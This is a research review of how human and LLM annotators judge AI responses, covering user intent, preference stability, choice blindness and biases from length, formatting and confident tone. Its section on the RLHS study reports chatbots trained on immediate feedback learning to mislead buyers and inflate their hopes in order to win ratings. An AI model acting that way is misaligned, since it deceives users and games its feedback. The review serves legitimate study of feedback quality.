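Researchers still use the next message to judge whether a user was satisfied. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) gives a procedure for doing this with software developers' prompts to an AI. If the next prompt is unclear, annotators look at the surrounding turns, and they mark it "Cannot Judge" if they can't decide within about three minutes. The procedure asks whether the developer was satisfied rather than whether the AI's response was correct, on the grounds that correctness is extremely hard to assess without fully understanding the task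 and what the user intended.

Annotators can also choose on behalf of somebody whose views are public. In *WikiPersonas*, Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of preferences for 50 famous people, with labels from GPT-4. To check the labels, they asked nine friends to choose responses for five of these people, including Donald Trump, Joe Biden and the actress Halle Berry. Each annotator had to pass a short quiz about the person or read at least that person's Wikipedia page. Two annotators then judged the same ten questions for each person.

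The human annotators matched GPT-4's choice 78% of the time on average. The mean kappa between the two human annotators was 0.49, ranging from 0.17 for Biden to 0.78 for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Tang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the task's ambiguity and gaps in annotators' knowledge, and many annotators reported feeling lost in the long responses.

The figures measure only how often annotators agreed with each other, since nobody asked Biden or Berry what they would have chosen. They may also overstate how well annotators can judge what someone wants. The instructions told annotators to assume that people like responses supporting their known views, and not to consider that someone might want to understand the opposing side. Following the same rule would make annotators more consistent even where the rule was wrong about the person. Agreement was still uneven, and an annotator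 who sees a single prompt from a stranger has far less information than one judging for a politician with a public record.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) comes closer to measuring error by using a language model as the user. The model played people with different profiles, asked an AI agent to carry out tasks on a computer and rated its own satisfaction from 1 to 5. Two human annotators then rated the same results, using the dialogue, the agent's final answer, the open browser tabs and, where applicable, the user's profile. They gave exactly the same rating as the simulated user only about 37% of the time. They matched an external automated judge more often, one annotator 48.6% of the time and the other 58.2%.

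So the annotators resembled another outside observer more than they resembled the user. If the same is true of real users, agreement between annotators and LLM judges will make both look better at understanding users than they are. The 37% measures error, but only about a simulated user, and a language model playing a role may not rate its satisfaction as a person with the same goals would. Ratings of 3 and 4 also count as a mismatch, so the figure can't be compared with rates for choosing between two responses.

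*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compares annotators' labels with those of the people they were judging, though the task was labeling emotions rather than AI responses. The writers of online posts labeled the emotions they had expressed. For each post, six other people and five language models then chose from 27 emotions and a neutral option. Three of the six people belonged to a group the writer was in, and three did not. Kappa between the outsiders' labels and the writers' own ranged from 0 to 0.45. If writers are the authority on what they meant to express, the outsiders were wrong wherever their labels differed. Picking a response may be easier than naming a feeling, because an annotator can misread a user's state of mind and still pick a useful response.

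### Letting the person who asked decide

Researchers can also avoid the guess altogether by having people judge answers to their own prompts, as Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues did for the PRISM dataset, published in 2024. According to Tang and colleagues, PRISM's participants came from various countries and each contributed up to six preference pairs. Participants chose the subject for some pairs, and the researchers steered them towards controversial subjects for others. Because participants knew what they had meant, they couldn't misread the prompt as an outsider could. Tang and colleagues consider the dataset good for evaluation but think it has too few pairs per person to train a model to fit an individual.

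First-person labels have weaknesses too. People don't always make the same choice twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgements after three days and preferred the same response in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Study participants may also have no real need behind their prompts. Eskenazi and colleagues give the example of a paid participant who asked a restaurant service for Eritrean food. When the system asked whether any kind of food would do, the participant said yes. Somebody who actually wanted an Eritrean meal would probably have objected.

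ChatGPT's comparison mode avoids that problem by occasionally asking users to choose between two responses to their own query, so the need is real. But as *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out, nobody controls the quality of these labels, and a user in a hurry may click on either response. A developer with these choices could give the same pairs to annotators to see how often they disagree with the user. Some disagreements would come from users' careless clicks, so the developer would need repeated choices from the same users to estimate how many were annotators' errors.

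Annotators can also lack knowledge that users have. For *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), two in-house annotators, one a specialist in code and mathematics, checked how responses changed when a model revised them. The material was so varied that they marked some examples "unfamiliar", and they could not rule out that the revisions had introduced new faults. An annotator who only reads code has to predict whether it works, which a user can find out by running it.

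### What a single-turn judgement cannot see

Annotators usually judge a clarifying question without seeing the answer it would lead to. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that this is why models so often assume one reading of an ambiguous request.

One proposal is to let annotators finish the exchange before labeling it. If a model asks which kind of football the user means, each annotator answers based on their own reading of the request, sees the model's next response, and judges whether the exchange gave them the answer they expected. The response that satisfies the most annotators is preferred. Ties go to a direct answer, so that models don't learn to ask needless questions.

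To test the idea, Zhang, Knox and Choi used factual questions for which earlier annotators had recorded several acceptable answers. They created one simulated user for each answer. They first trained three language models to ask clarifying questions, then trained them further with different kinds of preference label. The F1 score rewards a model for giving the answers that users expected without adding wrong ones:

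| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers only | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Clarifying questions, no preference labels | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| With labels from a single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| With labels based on the finished exchange | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Labels from a reward model trained on single-turn preferences helped Llama 2, made little difference to Gemma and slightly hurt Llama 3. Labels based on the finished exchange improved all three by 5 points or more. This supports the suspicion that single-turn labels are a poor guide to whether a question is useful.

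Clarifying intent doesn't explain all of the improvement. Llama 3's score also rose from 37.6 to 42.9 on questions with only one accepted answer, where there were no competing interpretations to resolve. The simulated users knew the answer, so their replies may have contained hints, even though the researchers removed replies that included it. The score also doesn't account for the annoyance of having to answer a question. A version of Llama 3 that could choose between asking and answering scored 29.1. It asked in just over half of cases, which some users might prefer to a model that asks every time. The scheme would work with human annotators, but all the experiments used simulated ones.

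LLM judges also seem to rate clarifying questions lower than direct answers. For underspecified prompts, Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared responses that asked for clarification with responses that covered several possible meanings. An LLM judge gave the questions an average of 6.94 out of 10 and the broader answers 8.48. Those scores could be reasonable, since a user may prefer reading two short answers to sending another message.

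Annotators also can't see what happens when the user acts on a response. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this gives models an incentive to raise false hopes. An evaluator who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice influences that prediction. Suppose a television has a 30% chance of meeting a buyer's needs, and buying it is worth +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. On average, buying is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the buyer would be better off not buying. If a chatbot convinces the buyer that the chance is 90%, the purchase appears to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Immediate ratings will then favour the misleading advice, and only ratings made after the television arrives will favour honest advice.

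Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on immediate feedback and on feedback given after the evaluator saw a simulation of what the customer would buy and how the purchase would turn out. A language model stood in for the evaluator in both cases. As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction ratings rose while the real value of the customers' choices fell.

They then tested two of the resulting chatbots on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asked a chatbot about products whose features they couldn't see. Participants decided whether to buy and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement and could return it. Finally, all participants rated their satisfaction again.

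| Chatbot's training | First rating | Second rating | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Feedback after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first ratings of the two chatbots were nearly identical, so a developer relying on immediate labels would have had no reason to prefer the second. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well participants' choices met their needs.

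The participants misjudged the products, which is a different error from misreading the user. They were judging advice given to themselves, and the researchers had told them exactly what to look for. The size of the drop depends on how badly the first chatbot misled people, so we can't infer from it how far ratings of ordinary assistants would fall.

Annotators who label one response at a time can be wrong about both the television and what the user wanted. Showing them the outcome would correct their false beliefs about the television, but they would still have to know that the user wanted 8K resolution.

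## Do annotators hold stable preferences between responses?

Training on an annotator's preference makes most sense if the annotator would report the same preference tomorrow, and people don't always do so. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who judged answers to their own queries often changed their minds within three days. Because they were judging for themselves, they can hardly have misread what the user wanted. Some of them may not have had a preference in the first place, a possibility social scientists have studied since the 1960s.

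### Answers without opinions

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same people gave to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the earlier answers predicted the later ones so poorly that many respondents seemed to be answering at random. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes, because the people giving them have no opinion on the question. They answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can change a lot when "I don't know" is an option.

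The psychologist Paul Slovic described a milder problem in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). People often have relevant tastes and values but no finished ranking of the options, so they construct a preference when asked, from whatever stands out at that moment. As a result, the same person may choose one option over another and then rate the rejected option higher. People also react differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% mortality rate. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference still contains some information about what the person cares about.

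In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of two faces, secretly handed them the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, a failure psychologists call choice blindness, and some gave detailed reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

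Choosing between two concrete responses may be easier than answering an abstract political question, so these findings don't show that preference labels are unstable. To find out, researchers have to test annotators directly.

### Asking the same person again

The simplest test is to have annotators compare the same responses again without seeing their first choice. The ten participants in the three-day retest preferred the same response again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had originally called it much better than the other, and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it slightly better.

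If people's second answers had been unrelated to their first, fewer would have matched, about 41%. That figure is below half because participants could also say that the two responses were about the same, as they did in 18% of the judgements in the main dataset. But the samples are so small that chance could explain the whole gap in consistency between strong and slight preferences. The researchers had also selected pairs that differed substantially, and people may be less consistent when two responses are more alike.

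We can't tell from a repeat rate whether preferences are weak throughout or firm in some cases and absent in others. Leaving ties aside, participants would repeat 73.9% of strong preferences if they picked their favourite about 85% of the time, which is the probability the Bradley–Terry formula gives for a score difference of 1.7 with β = 1. They would also repeat 73.9% if they had firm preferences on 48% of the pairs and tossed a coin on the rest. Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish the two, because all three answers would agree 61% of the time in either case. With four rounds the predictions differ slightly, with all four answers agreeing 51% of the time under weak preferences and 54% under the mixture.

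The difference may not matter much for training. If annotators choose at random between two equally good responses, the reward model correctly learns to give them equal scores. Random choices do more harm when one response is better for the user, because the labels then understate how much better it is. It is worse still if annotators without a preference all lean the same way, because that is a shared bias.

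Preferences are more stable when the choice is clear-cut. In two studies in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), participants answered some moral dilemmas repeatedly and were more consistent on the uncontroversial ones, where over 99% of answers agreed across participants. On the controversial dilemmas in the second study, some people gave the same answer every time, while the least consistent person was stable only 50% of the time. Stability also depends on the type of judgement. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, and their ratings were highly consistent when they later saw the same pair in reverse order.

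People's general preferences for how AI should behave also seem to last. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 participants in the PRISM dataset, who had described in 2023 how they wanted AI to behave. About 22 months later, 92% agreed that their description still reflected their preferences. Just under half edited it when given the chance, but the edits were usually small.

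Choice blindness may partly explain this encouraging result. Participants saw their old statement before saying whether they still agreed with it, and people often accept statements attributed to them. Asking for a new description would have been a harder test. People with stable general wishes may also choose inconsistently between particular responses. In the same experiment, participants' ratings and rankings of four models put the same one first only 68.8% of the time, although the change of format may explain some of the disagreement.

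### Different scores for similar material

Few preference datasets contain repeated questions, so researchers have also looked for people who happened to judge similar material more than once. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that developers should establish whether labels record preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of response and applied the distinction to 44 cases from PRISM in which a participant gave inconsistent scores to the same response:

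| Kind of response | Where it comes from | Example of inconsistent scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but answers anyway | A routine greeting: 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The annotator judges by whatever is salient | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | The annotator misunderstands the task or reads carelessly | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 |
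| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, though it may be unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 |

PRISM participants rated up to four responses by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the underlying score of 1 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to measure how similar prompts were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. They found 683 pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 in which both ratings came from the same person. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these pairs (19.9%).

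That rate may overstate how often people contradict themselves. Nearly all the 136 pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses, so participants may have had a reason to score the others differently. The table includes only the 44 pairs whose identical responses also came from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common each kind of response is among consistent ratings, because they classified only inconsistent ones.

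The inconsistency rate also depends heavily on which pairs are compared. It rises to 54.9% with the same similarity threshold but a wider pool of 43,933 pairs. PRISM participants routinely rated several different responses to one prompt. If the wider pool includes pairs of these responses, many of the differences in score show only that participants liked one response more than another.

In the most striking of the 44 cases, a participant who typed "Hello" gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues called this a non-attitude because they couldn't think of any preference that would explain the scores. They used the same reasoning for all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and other small talk. Their reading is plausible, but it makes the classification depend partly on the researchers' view of which topics people can have preferences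 about.

Some of these cases may come from participants who saw two identical responses side by side and moved only one slider, rather than from repeated questions. After the opening turn, PRISM participants rated two responses from the same model, and short replies can easily come out identical. Four of the published examples include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the scale, which fits an unmoved slider but doesn't prove it.

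Ghafouri and colleagues consider a related objection, that annotators are inconsistent because they aren't paying attention. They reply that annotators who pass attention checks are still inconsistent, and that the inconsistencies depend on the content and wording of what people are judging. Their second dataset gives some support for this.

### Rating harm under different wordings

The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), is less like RLHF because its 100 annotators rated prompts and never compared responses. They rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. A language model had written eleven versions of each original prompt, ranging from benign to clearly harmful, and the researchers kept at most two of the eleven.

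Ghafouri and colleagues lowered their similarity threshold to 0.7 for this dataset and found seven pairs of similar prompts. Annotators' scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases (35.7%). But the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs. In one of these, the first prompt asked how a school records grades and the second asked what personal details it keeps about pupils. In about 106 of the 240 cases, the annotator scored the more harmful prompt over 15 points higher, and the researchers count those answers as consistent in the paper's appendix.

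The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent make a fairer test. Annotators' scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases overall, but the pairs varied widely:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average scores | Differences over 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

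Annotators were not equally inconsistent on the Goldman Sachs prompts and the others, so careless clicking probably doesn't explain all of this. Inattention may account for about 5% of cases, but people also seem to find some questions harder to judge. One person scored the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. An annotator who doesn't know how a reactor works may rely on how alarming the request sounds.

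A better noise model could absorb only some of this inconsistency. A developer could, for example, estimate a separate β for each annotator or allow some items to be noisier than others. That would suit the app prompts, where individual scores moved a great deal but the averages hardly changed. On the reactor prompts, however, the average fell by 15 points, so collecting more ratings would only confirm the difference. The developer would also have to build in the assumption that wording shouldn't matter. That assumption is debatable here because one reactor prompt mentions ignoring alarms and rapidly increasing reactivity, and some annotators may reasonably have read it as the more dangerous request.

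Ghafouri and colleagues accept the use of noise models for weak preferences. Someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and a developer can defensibly train on it. They object to treating non-attitudes and reactions to wording as the same kind of noise. They also argue that inconsistency is systematic, since the more inconsistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average than the other half.

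This part of the argument is weaker because it uses a different measure of inconsistency. The researchers grouped prompts into themes such as child harm or privacy, and compared how much a person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. But PluriHarms deliberately mixes mild and serious prompts, so a person who carefully distinguishes between them will look inconsistent, while someone who rates everything about child harm as very harmful will look consistent. The careful person will also give lower scores on average, which could produce the 13-point gap even if everyone's preferences were stable.

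The paper uses the same measure for its headline result, that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix describes a simulation with panels of five annotators. Drawing panels only from the more consistent half of annotators reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing them only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The two counts add up to 18.7% of prompts, so the headline figure may combine them. The reversals are concentrated among borderline prompts, where replacing a few annotators can easily change the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

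Consistency checks can also miss differences in how annotators interpret a criterion. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could repeat their own answers on a retest, so the retest wouldn't reveal that their labels measure different things.

### Swapping the annotator's choice

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the photograph experiment to preference labels. Fifty crowd workers each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preference labels from Anthropic. Half of their choices were each followed by a page that showed one response and asked why it was better. On four of these pages, the heading "You selected this response as the better one" appeared with the response the worker had rejected.

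Workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 workers objected to none. One worker had chosen a response that explained why people call Lucifer the morning star by tracing the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed a response claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the worker praised it for being specific and accurate.

It would be easy to conclude that these workers had never had a real preference, but failing to notice a swap doesn't show that. They may have had good reasons for their choice and then trusted the page to display it correctly, especially since the other response was no longer visible. Their explanations suggest that many remembered something about the response they had chosen:

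| What the explanation referred to | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9.0% |
| The response the worker had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| The response on the page | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either response | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the explanations clearly adopted the content of the swapped response, and more than a third still matched the original choice. The exact shares are uncertain because language models did most of the sorting, but that many matches would be surprising if all the original choices had been arbitrary.

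Some workers also noticed a swap without objecting. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the worker wrote that the response wasn't the one they had selected, so criticizing the response wasn't enough. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine workers who had never objected described the swaps. Wu also cites *Restoring Sight in Choice Blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), which reports evidence from pupil measurements that people noticed swaps without saying so.

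Wu argues that a worker who notices a swap but says nothing leaves the same corrupted label as one who doesn't notice. But labelling software normally saves a choice when the annotator makes it, and nobody swaps it afterwards, so the 91% figure is not an error rate for preference labels. It does suggest that annotators would miss many mistakes if a faulty interface recorded the wrong response, or if a developer asked them to confirm old choices. Such mistakes might also influence later labels, since earlier experiments found that false feedback about which face people had chosen affected their later choices.

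Wu did not show workers the same pairs again, so we don't know whether their original choices were stable. Wu lists this retest as future work. If workers who missed the swaps repeated their choices as often as those who caught them, choice blindness would be a poor guide to whether a preference is real. Workers also agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time, so the pairs may have been unusually hard to judge.

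### LLM judges and their earlier choices

Using LLM judges may not avoid these problems, because some models accept false claims about which response they preferred. Wu tested fifteen language models from eight providers, most of them released in 2024 or 2025, on 200 pairs of responses each. After a model chose a response and explained its choice, Wu calmly told it that it had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. Models accepted it more often when their original choice disagreed with the human label.

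The models had an advantage over the crowd workers because their earlier answer was still in the conversation. When Wu had them first answer with a letter and no explanation, four of the fifteen became significantly more likely to accept the false claim. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected nearly all the false claims, so Wu's summary that removing the reasoning raises blindness to over 50% describes the worst case better than the typical one.

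Open disagreement was much more effective. In another condition, the message said that the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider. Among the thirteen models that Wu tested correctly in this condition, the median model changed its answer 91.4% of the time. This shows that disagreement can easily change a model's judgement, but not that its first answer was arbitrary. Developers can avoid the problem by collecting one answer per pair and not challenging it.

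### What flipped labels do to a reward model

Wu also measured how much unreliable labels would harm reward models. Wu took about 160,000 training pairs from HH-RLHF, reversed a random share of the labels and trained two kinds of reward model, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's average margin, which is the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Halving the larger model's margin took 33%. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response scores higher, barely changed at first.

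The Bradley–Terry formula explains why. Suppose annotators choose the better of two responses 80% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.39 with β = 1. Flipping a share s of the labels changes that 80% to 0.8(1 − s) + 0.2s. The better response keeps its majority until s reaches one half, so a reward model with enough data would still rank it first, by a shrinking margin:

| Labels flipped | Labels favouring the better response | Score difference | Accuracy lost by Wu's smaller model |
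|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | – |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

A smaller margin isn't always harmful, because if every score shrinks by the same proportion, the reward model still picks the same response from any set. But the flips also changed some rankings. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model disagreed with the version trained on unflipped labels on 11% of test pairs, and with 30% flipped, it disagreed on 20%. With half flipped, the labels carried no information about which response was preferred, and the model tended to rank responses by length.

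Wu then had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt and scored those picks with an uncorrupted reward model. The benefit of choosing from more responses shrank as corruption increased, and disappeared at 50%. Even the model trained on random labels scored its own picks higher as the number of responses grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the responses were steadily improving. The uncorrupted model was trained on the same labels before they were corrupted, so the test measures how far the picks departed from those labels, not whether users would have liked them.

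The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left much of it intact. Wu takes this as a warning, since people and models are probably least reliable on close calls. But the test reversed every close call, and an annotator with no preference would get about half of them right by chance, so non-attitudes should do less damage.

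The three-day retest can't show how close real labels are to either of these thresholds, because Wu added flips to labels that already contained people's own inconsistency. If ties are left aside and every choice is equally reliable, repeating 68% of choices means that each label departs from the person's usual preference about 20% of the time. That is more than the 16% at which the smaller model's margin halved, but the 16% counts only the flips Wu added.

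## Which qualities of a response sway annotators beyond its usefulness?

An annotator may have to look up facts, run code or follow a long argument to judge a response thoroughly, but can quickly see that it is long, tidy and confident. Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick argued in 2002 that people often replace a hard question with an easier one without realising it, which they called attribute substitution. An annotator trying to decide whether a response is accurate might instead judge whether it sounds accurate.

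Visible qualities such as length often accompany useful ones, so it is hard to prove that they sway annotators beyond a response's usefulness. A long answer, for example, may contain more of what the user needs. To isolate the effect of length, researchers have to hold usefulness constant or measure it separately, and few studies fully do either.

### Length

One proposed explanation for annotators' preference for long answers is the effort heuristic, the tendency to judge something by how much work seems to have gone into it. Justin Kruger and colleagues described this heuristic in 2004. Annotators may also have learned that long answers tend to be thorough, and so judge thoroughness by length.

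*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of the problem in RLHF. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) cites it for correlations between response length and preference labels, but these could arise just because better models write longer answers.

Chatbot Arena, a website where people submit a prompt and vote between answers from two unnamed models, offered a way to address that. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the site's researchers added style to the Bradley–Terry formula they used to rank models. With length as the only style feature, it reads

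P(A beats B) = σ(m(A) − m(B) + g × z).

Here m is a model's strength, z is the difference in length between the two answers, and g is the weight voters give to that difference. The researchers divided the difference by the combined length, so a gap of 20 tokens matters much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens than between answers of 20 and 40. They then rescaled the result to compare length with other features.

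The regression can estimate g because each model writes longer answers than its opponents on some prompts and shorter ones on others. If a model wins more often when its answer is the longer one, the extra wins count towards g instead of the model's strength.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Between equally strong models, an answer one unit ahead on the length scale would win about 56% of votes, while one that was one unit ahead on lists would win about 51%. Controlling for all four features moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th in the rankings, Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Chen, Chiang and colleagues repeated the analysis in April 2025 with tone and emoji added, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, and found almost the same coefficient for length, 0.238.

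Controlling for style has since become more common. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* uses style-controlled scores, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) includes style control in its ranking method.

But the regression doesn't show whether voters like length itself or something that comes with it. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps may make an answer both longer and better. The estimate of g then includes some of the effect of quality, so controlling for length also removes credit for that quality from the model's score.

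More votes wouldn't solve this. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove it in *BA-DPO* for a version of the formula in which each annotator gives a personal bonus to responses with some attribute. Suppose one annotator seems to add 0.8 points to long responses and another 0.2. Both amounts may be bias, or long responses may really be worth 0.2 points more, in which case the second annotator is unbiased and the first adds only 0.6. Each vote has the same probability under either account, so we can learn from the votes how much the annotators differ but not what length is worth.

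The largest recent measurement of people's preference for longer answers has the same limitation. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 PRISM participants gave in late 2023. They compared answers to the same prompt, controlling for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on the 100-point scale, while an answer one standard deviation more relevant, measured by how close it was in meaning to the prompt, scored 3.69 points higher.

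In later turns, where both answers came from the same model, length added only 1.84 points. Other differences between models' answers may have inflated the first figure, or two answers from the same model may differ less in length.

### What happens when researchers change the length

An experiment in *JudgmentBench* comes closer to isolating the effect of length. Attorneys compared legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three intended levels of quality. The better document was longer in 99.3% of pairs, so the researchers regenerated some of the weaker documents to make them longer than the better ones. Twelve of the original attorneys then made 300 comparisons of these longer versions with the unchanged better documents. Their preference for the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

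The researchers split the original preference into a part Q for quality and a part L for length, in percentage points. If the new versions reversed only the effect of length, then

50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7,

so L is 13.3 and Q is 7.0. About two thirds of the better document's advantage would then come from length. The researchers caution that the longer versions may also contain more useful analysis, in which case the attorneys had a good reason to change their minds.

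The attorneys' original choices hardly depended on how much longer the better document was. They preferred it 64.0% of the time when it was less than about 340 words longer and 65.7% of the time when it was more than 960 words longer. If they had been judging by apparent effort, that rate should have risen more as the gap grew.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o to try to lengthen answers to 100 Chatbot Arena questions without adding content or changing anything else. They then had it shorten the longer answers, so that both versions had been through a rewrite. Three crowd workers judged each pair, and the majority preferred the longer version only 33.7% of the time, which matches 30 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority.

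This counts against the simplest form of the effort heuristic, since people seem to dislike extra words that add nothing. But the two versions appeared side by side and made the same points, so the padding was easy to spot. It would be harder to spot in an ordinary comparison, where the responses say different things. None of these studies asked annotators how much effort they thought a response had taken, so the effort heuristic remains a guess.

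Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores rose with length, but only until repetition became a problem. Length may also affect whether people notice mistakes. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people had an estimated 54% chance of correctly judging a medium-length incorrect answer, compared with 25% for a short one and 31% for a long one.

### Formatting

Lists and headings make a response easier to scan. Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily people take something in, and research that Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer reviewed in 2009 suggests easy-to-read text makes a better impression regardless of its substance.

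Observational evidence suggests that formatting sways annotators less than length does. In the PRISM data, Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that responses with one standard deviation more lists and headings scored 1.93 points higher. In the Arena data, lists had a coefficient of 0.111 when LMSYS controlled for formatting alone, but adding length to the regression reduced it to 0.031. Most of the apparent preference for lists was therefore hard to distinguish from a preference for the longer answers that contained them.

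People preferred structure much more strongly when they saw the same answer with and without it. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, they chose the structured version about as often as reward models, which chose it 89.5% of the time. We can't check exactly what the plainer versions looked like, because the published instruction for producing them is about removing flattery, which is probably a copying error.

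In a sample of 2,500 pairs from a popular collection of training data, the structured response was preferred in 65.5% of the pairs where only one response was structured. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute those choices to human annotators, but the collection combines several datasets, and some of its labels may not come from people.

None of this tests whether processing fluency is responsible. A numbered list can help someone following a recipe find the next step faster, so an annotator who prefers the list may be right. To test whether structure makes a response seem better than it is, researchers could present the same claims with and without it and see whether annotators rate the structured version as more accurate.

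### Confident tone

The best evidence on confidence comes from a two-part study by Hosking and colleagues. In the first part, crowd workers checked 900 responses for ten types of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A separate group gave the same responses overall scores. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the score.

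Refusals lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresenting the request lowered it much less, so a response could easily contain a false claim and still score well. The regression may understate how much people care about accuracy, though, because the second part of the study suggests that the workers looking for errors missed many of them. Their marks would then be a poor measure of which responses were false.

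To check that annotators were paying attention, the researchers sometimes replaced a response with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. Annotators should mark such a response down for relevance, and they rated it lower than the genuine one over 97% of the time. But they also marked it as factually wrong more often, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of what the prompt asked for.

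Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators formed a bad first impression and then expected to find errors. This resembles the halo effect, in which an overall impression affects how people judge specific qualities. In a 1977 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, students who saw a lecturer behave warmly found his accent more appealing than students who saw him behave coldly did. The attention check fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because some annotators may have taken "factually incorrect" to mean "the wrong answer to this question".

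For the second part, the researchers generated new responses under hidden instructions, such as to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way. Crowd workers again looked for errors. Because the instructions could change how many errors the responses really contained, the researchers also checked a sample of 300 themselves. These are the shares of responses that each group marked as factually wrong, leaving out refusals:

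| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex, technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found about twice as many factual errors in assertive responses as in cautious ones, but crowd workers marked fewer than a third as many in the assertive responses as in the cautious ones. Dividing the workers' error rates by the researchers' suggests that the workers caught roughly a tenth of the errors in assertive responses and over half of those in cautious ones.

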